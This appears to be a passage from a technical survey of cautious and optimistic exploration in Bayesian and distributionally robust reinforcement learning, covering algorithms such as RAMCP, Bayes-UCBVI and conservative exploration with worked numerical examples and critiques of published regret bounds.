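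Later results weaken the case against optimism itself. In May 2019, a month after the OFVF paper, *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (Tossou, Basu and Dimitrakakis, 2019) presented UCRL-V, an optimistic algorithm that uses the estimated variance to set the width of its confidence intervals. Its regret grows as √(DSAT) up to logarithmic factors, which matches the lower bound that Jaksch and colleagues had proved. *A Provably Efficient Model-Free Posterior Sampling Method for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that posterior sampling can match the regret guarantees of optimistic algorithms in a wide range of settings, and concludes that there is no gap in statistical efficiency between the two approaches.

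These results concern how fast regret can grow, and an algorithm with the best possible rate may still explore too much in a particular problem. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective* (2024) describes optimistic methods as less efficient than posterior sampling and attributes this to how they build their confidence sets. OFVF improves each set separately, which was enough to beat BayesUCRL, but the excess optimism in RiverSwim comes from using all the sets together.

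## Cautious exploration after OFVF, 2019 to 2026

An agent that plans for the worst case may never find out that its plan is wrong. Suppose one action earns a known 0.4 per step. The other is the uncertain action from the running example, which the agent has tried ten times. Its posterior mean is 0.46, its 10% quantile is 0.29 and its true value is 0.5. A cautious agent compares 0.29 with 0.4 and takes the known action. Like the agent in the previous section that planned with the posterior mean, it never collects more data about the uncertain action, and it earns 0.1 less per step than it could.

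An optimistic agent uses the upper quantile, 0.64, and tries the uncertain action. If that action were really worth 0.3, the agent would need about 60 more trials to establish that it is worth less than 0.4, and would lose about 6 in total over those trials. The cautious agent's loss passes 6 after 60 steps and keeps growing.

A rare disaster reverses the comparison, as the delivery robot's shortcut did. Suppose the uncertain action gives a reward of 0.5, or −5 if there is an accident, and the agent has tried it ten times without one. With a uniform prior on the chance of an accident, the optimistic value is 0.45 and the cautious value is −0.54. The optimistic agent, like OFVF, keeps trying the action. If the true chance is 5%, each trial loses 0.175 on average compared with the known action, and a single accident cancels the extra reward from 54 safe trials.

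Several groups have looked for ways to learn in the first case without paying so much in the second.

### Explore optimistically, deploy cautiously

*Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that plans differently when collecting data and when choosing the final policy. The agent keeps an interval of possible values for each transition probability. It explores by planning for the best case within these intervals and updates them after each batch of data. The user can stop at any time and receive the policy that performs best in the worst case, along with its worst-case performance.

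In the first example, this agent would keep trying the uncertain action while still recommending the known one. After about 50 trials, the lower quantile would pass 0.4 and the recommendation would change.

The method offers two kinds of interval. The first comes from Hoeffding's inequality and is meant to contain the true model with a chosen probability. This requires splitting the allowed chance of error among all the transitions, but the printed formula instead divides the width of each interval by the number of transitions. With ten observations, three possible transitions and a 10% allowed chance of error, each interval should extend 0.45 either side of the estimate, but the printed formula gives 0.13. An interval that narrow would miss a true probability of 0.5 about a third of the time.

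The second kind starts from a prior interval and a range for how much data the prior is worth. It can widen again when new data conflict with the old, so it can follow a changing environment, but it has no comparable guarantee.

Even correct Hoeffding intervals lose their guarantee if the user decides when to stop by looking at the results. The Bayesian guarantee still holds if the prior is right, because it is conditional on the observed data. A planner could therefore explore with OFVF and, whenever the user stops, compute an RSVF policy and bound from the same posterior.

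The protection begins only at deployment. Suilen and colleagues assume that the agent can sample freely from the real environment, and they chose optimistic exploration because exploring with a robust policy can be slower. This approach is reasonable in a simulator, but not where accidents during learning are the main concern.

### Add noise to the cautious values

In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Derman, Mann and colleagues (2019) have the agent follow a robust policy while it learns. They object that RSVF works offline from a fixed batch of data, needs too much computation for large problems, and assumes a single fixed model. Their agent instead rebuilds an L1 ball around the posterior mean as data arrive and computes robust values from it.

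To keep the agent exploring, they add random noise to each robust value. The size of the noise comes from an upper bound w on the posterior variance of that value, which satisfies an equation of its own:

w(s, a) = ν(s, a) + γ² · (expected w at the next state and action)

The expectation uses the average worst-case transition probabilities. The first term, ν, measures uncertainty about the current step and shrinks with experience. In practice, ν is set to β²/n, where n is the number of visits and β is a constant the user chooses. The second term carries uncertainty back from later steps, so the agent may head for distant parts of the environment it knows little about. At each step, the agent draws a standard normal number ζ for every action and takes the action with the highest robust value plus ζ√w.

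In the first example, a ball of radius 0.5 gives the uncertain action a robust value of 0.21. With β = 1 and ten visits, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, so the agent tries the action about 27% of the time. After 1,000 visits, the noise is ten times smaller, but the robust value has risen only to about 0.25 because the radius stays fixed. The agent therefore almost never picks the action, even though it is better in the real environment.

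This is because the method aims to prepare for changes in the environment as well as errors in the estimates. More data can remove the errors but doesn't rule out a later change. In experiments, a neural-network version adapted to changed dynamics significantly faster than robust methods with fixed sets.

The theorem bounds the variance of the robust values, but not regret or the losses during learning. The noise can raise the value of a dangerous action. Because the radius isn't chosen to meet a confidence level, the final robust values aren't safe estimates of the return.

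### Plan the learning itself

Both of these methods add exploration to a plan, whereas *Robust and Adaptive Planning under Model Uncertainty* (Sharma, Harrison and colleagues, 2019) makes it part of the planning itself. The policy can depend on everything the agent has seen so far, so the planner can account for both what the agent will learn from a trial and the reward it will give up.

Suppose the agent has ten steps, and the uncertain action gives a reward of either 1 every time or 0 every time, with equal probability. One trial reveals which. If the agent never tries the action, its total reward is 4. Trying it once and then taking the better action gives a total of 10 if the uncertain reward is 1, and 3.6 if it is 0. A pure worst-case planner never tries the action because 3.6 is less than 4.

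Sharma and colleagues replace the worst case with a coherent risk measure, such as conditional value at risk. They treat planning as a game in which an adversary reweights the models within fixed limits. If the measure averages over the worst 80% of models, the adversary can raise the bad model's probability from 50% to 62.5%. Trying once is then worth 6.0, so the agent explores. If a trial under the bad model also carries a penalty of 5, the value of trying drops to 2.9 and the agent stays with the known action. A planner that averaged over the models would value the trial at 4.3 and explore.

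The algorithm, RAMCP, finds the policy by playing this game repeatedly. In each round, a tree search improves the agent's policy against the adversary's average choice so far, and a linear program finds the reweighting under which the agent's average policy performs worst. One version provably converges to the optimal policy. A faster version has no such proof but gave comparable results in tests on a bandit problem and a simulated patient treatment.

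Conditional value at risk never exceeds value at risk, so an exactly computed policy's value under it is also a safe return estimate. Unlike RSVF's estimate, it covers the whole episode, including return lost while learning. The adversary also partly protects against a poor prior, although it can't give weight to a model the prior excludes. The method needs a finite list of models, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps.

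### Limit the losses against an existing policy

People who already use a policy may accept exploration if it never reduces performance much. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) requires that the agent not perform significantly worse than the known baseline policy at any point during learning. The agent follows an ordinary exploration algorithm only when its accumulated rewards would make up for a poor result. Otherwise, it follows the baseline.

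Suppose the baseline is the known action, worth 0.4, and the owners tolerate a total 10% below the baseline's. Each baseline step then adds 0.04 to the exploration budget. An untried action that might earn nothing could use up 0.36 of that budget, so the agent can try it once after nine baseline steps. If the action might instead earn −5, the agent must wait 134 steps.

According to the paper, the agent can't be guaranteed to do at least as well as the baseline at every step. In a problem with several states, exploration may leave the agent in a state the baseline would never have reached, and switching back to the baseline policy doesn't immediately restore the baseline's performance.

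A budget also lets the agent perform badly for a stretch late in learning, once it has built up a large enough surplus of reward. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) therefore applies the limit to the expected reward of every episode. In the example, an agent that values the uncertain action at its lower quantile, 0.29, could meet the limit by taking it with a probability of up to 36% in each one-step episode. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) looks for a version of the method that doesn't need to estimate a model.

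Of the approaches described here, this one gives the most direct protection during learning, and that protection holds with high probability. But it needs an acceptable baseline, and it limits only the expected loss, so a single accident can still happen. After learning, the agent should approach the optimal policy, since the underlying algorithm still minimizes regret.

### A regret bound for optimism with quantiles

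OFVF had no regret bound, partly because its estimates could be higher than necessary by an unknown amount. Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues (2022), in *From Dirichlet to Rubin*, avoided this by dropping the ambiguity set. Their algorithm, Bayes-UCBVI, puts an upper posterior quantile directly into the Bellman equation:

Q_h(s, a) = r_h(s, a) + the κ-quantile of p·V_{h+1}

Here h is the step within an episode, p follows the posterior, and κ is close to 1. V_{h+1}, the optimistic value function for the next step, is the highest Q_{h+1} in each state. This resembles the VaR Bellman operator, but with a high quantile instead of a low one.

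OFVF searches for candidate value functions because it shares RSVF's dependency loop. There is no such loop when the number of steps is fixed. The value after the last step is zero, and the agent works backward from there, computing each step's values from those of the next step. It has therefore already computed V_{h+1} when it needs a quantile of p·V_{h+1}. Russel and colleagues defined exploration in episodes of fixed length, so OFVF's search was avoidable in its own setting.

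Working backwards also explains how the guarantee can be frequentist, which RSVF's can't be. If the estimates for step h + 1 are at least as high as the true optimal values, the computed quantile is at least as high as the quantile for the true optimal values, because the quantile update is monotone. The proof then only has to show that the quantile for the true optimal values is high enough. Sampling errors can't distort these values because they don't depend on the data.

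Tiapkin and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the regret after T episodes of H steps is at most about

√(H³SAT)

apart from logarithmic factors and a term that matters less as T grows. This matches the known lower bound. The best bound they cite for PSRL without averaging over a prior is about H²S√(AT), which is larger by a factor of √(HS), although they expect that their analysis could improve it.

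The version in the theorem is extremely optimistic. Its prior consists of imaginary transitions to an invented state that pays 2 per step forever, twice the highest real reward. For 1,000 episodes, the formula requires at least 114 such transitions, plus a constant, for every state, action and step. The quantile is also so extreme that, after ten real visits with δ = 0.1, it leaves a tail of at most about one in 400 billion, far too small to estimate from posterior draws. The theorem doesn't apply to the milder settings that a practical version needs.

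Bayes-UCBVI fills the gap in OFVF's theory but does not explore cautiously. It initially assumes that every untried action leads to a highly rewarding state, so in the accident example it would repeat the dangerous action until the data showed that the action was a poor choice.

### Start cautious and become optimistic

A quantile can express caution as easily as optimism, so an agent can use the same equation for both and change the level over time. *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* proposes the following level for each state and action:

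α = max{ 1 − δ · r · ln(2k)/√k, α_min }

Here k is the number of times the agent has made a new plan, and r is the number of visits to the state-action pair divided by the average over all pairs. The setting δ controls early caution, and α_min is the lowest level allowed.

With δ = 1, the level for a pair with an average number of visits is lowest at the fourth plan, then rises to 0.47 by the hundredth and 0.90 by the ten-thousandth. For a pair with a tenth of the average visits, the level never falls below about 0.90. An untried dangerous action can therefore look attractive once the agent has tried other actions often enough, even early in learning.

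The paper proves that regret, averaged over the prior, grows as √T, where T now counts single steps. It suggests setting δ = 1/√(SA) to match the best known dependence on the number of states S and actions A. In RiverSwim, which has 12 state-action pairs, that setting never takes a pair with an average number of visits below the 0.70 quantile, so the agent loses most of its early caution. Larger values of δ restore the caution but raise the regret bound.

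The tests reproduced the opening example. In a six-state RiverSwim, an agent that always used the 0.1 quantile stayed near the starting point and collected little more than the small reward there. With ten states, even an agent that used the median got stuck. The adaptive method reached the far end and had lower regret than a version of PSRL.

The other test was a frozen lake with a shortcut that led into a hole 70% or 90% of the time. The agent could climb out of a hole, but this took five attempts on average. The cautious agents and the adaptive one all had lower regret than PSRL in this test. Among the fixed levels, 0.3 generally did better than 0.5, while 0.1 was sometimes worse than 0.3.

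### Learn in one environment for use in another

In online distributionally robust reinforcement learning, a separate line of work, an agent learns a policy in one environment for use in another that may differ. The ambiguity set surrounds the training environment and doesn't shrink with data, because it represents future change. Researchers measure robust regret, which is the total, over K episodes, of the gap between the best possible worst-case return and the worst-case return of each episode's policy. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) uses the same measure for problems too large for a table of states.

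Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) prove in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* that such learning can be impossible. Their example has a good state, with a reward of 1 per step, and a bad state, with a reward of 0. In training, the agent starts in the good state and never leaves it. One of two actions in the bad state is more likely to lead back, but the agent can't learn which because it never visits the bad state. After training, the adversary can move the agent there with probability ρ.

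Suppose the chances of getting back are 0.9 and 0.5, ρ is 0.1, and an episode has three steps. The wrong choice then lowers the worst-case return by 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. Any agent can only guess, so in at least one of the two environments it loses an average of 0.02 per episode, however long it trains. For episodes of H steps, Lu and colleagues extend this to a robust regret proportional to ρHK. They add that a tiny chance of reaching the bad state in training, such as 2⁻ᴴ, hardly helps, because the agent would need exponentially many episodes to learn about it. A simulator that can start in any state avoids the problem.

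Learning becomes possible again if at least one state has a worst-case value of zero whatever the agent does, like a robot that has broken down. The adversary's most damaging use of its freedom is then to send the agent to that state, where there is nothing to learn. Under this condition, Lu and colleagues give an algorithm with robust regret of about

√( min(H, 1/ρ) · H²SAK )

With 100 steps and ρ = 0.1, the minimum is 10 instead of 100, so the agent needs about a tenth as many episodes as an ordinary learner. A larger set makes learning easier here because the adversary can end any run of high rewards after about 1/ρ steps, which limits how much state values can differ. At ρ = 0 the bound matches the best possible rate for ordinary learning.

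*Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025) instead assumes that the agent visits no state more than C times as often in the worst case as in training. Its regret bounds grow as √(CK), and a lower bound grows at the same rate. In the two-state example, C is infinite.

In *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025) claim they need no such condition if the uncertainty set uses the χ² distance, which doesn't let the adversary add new next states. For a set of size σ, they give an upper bound on robust regret of about √(H⁴(1+σ)SAK) and a lower bound of the same form.

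A simple example contradicts the upper bound. Suppose each training episode starts with 20 fair coin flips. Any head takes the agent to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step until the episode ends. After 20 tails, the agent must choose between two buttons, and only one gives a reward, which is 1. At σ = 1, a χ² set lets the adversary make every flip come up tails, so the worst-case return depends only on which button the agent chooses. In training, the agent reaches the buttons about once in a million episodes. Each additional flip doubles the number of episodes needed to reach them, but the claimed bound grows only polynomially with the number of steps. The lower bound also fails at σ = 0, where it is √H times larger than the regret Bayes-UCBVI achieves.

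For sets based on relative entropy, Ghosh and colleagues' upper bound contains an exponential factor, which is about 10⁴³ for ten steps. In tests on a gambling game and a frozen lake, averaged over ten runs, their algorithm had lower robust regret than two earlier algorithms.

When the robust regret bounds hold, the average shortfall of the policies used in training tends to zero, and the agent can output a policy whose worst-case return is nearly the best possible. But the bounds don't limit the loss in any single episode, and both groups' algorithms explore optimistically.

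### Keep learning after deployment

The agent cannot do well in the two-state example because it stops learning before the environment changes. If it kept learning, it could try both actions when it first reached the bad state. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) formalizes this idea by treating an entire learning algorithm as one policy whose actions depend on the past.

Suppose the adversary must choose one model at the start and keep it, and the algorithm's regret grows more slowly than time under every model in the set. The algorithm's average reward then approaches the optimum for whichever model the adversary chose. No policy can beat the optimum under any model, so exploring this way also gives the best possible worst-case average reward in the long run.

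This applies only to the long-run average, which doesn't reflect what the agent loses while learning. It also requires an environment where the agent can recover from early mistakes. If one wrong action causes a permanent loss and the agent can't tell in advance which action that is, no algorithm can keep regret low under every model.
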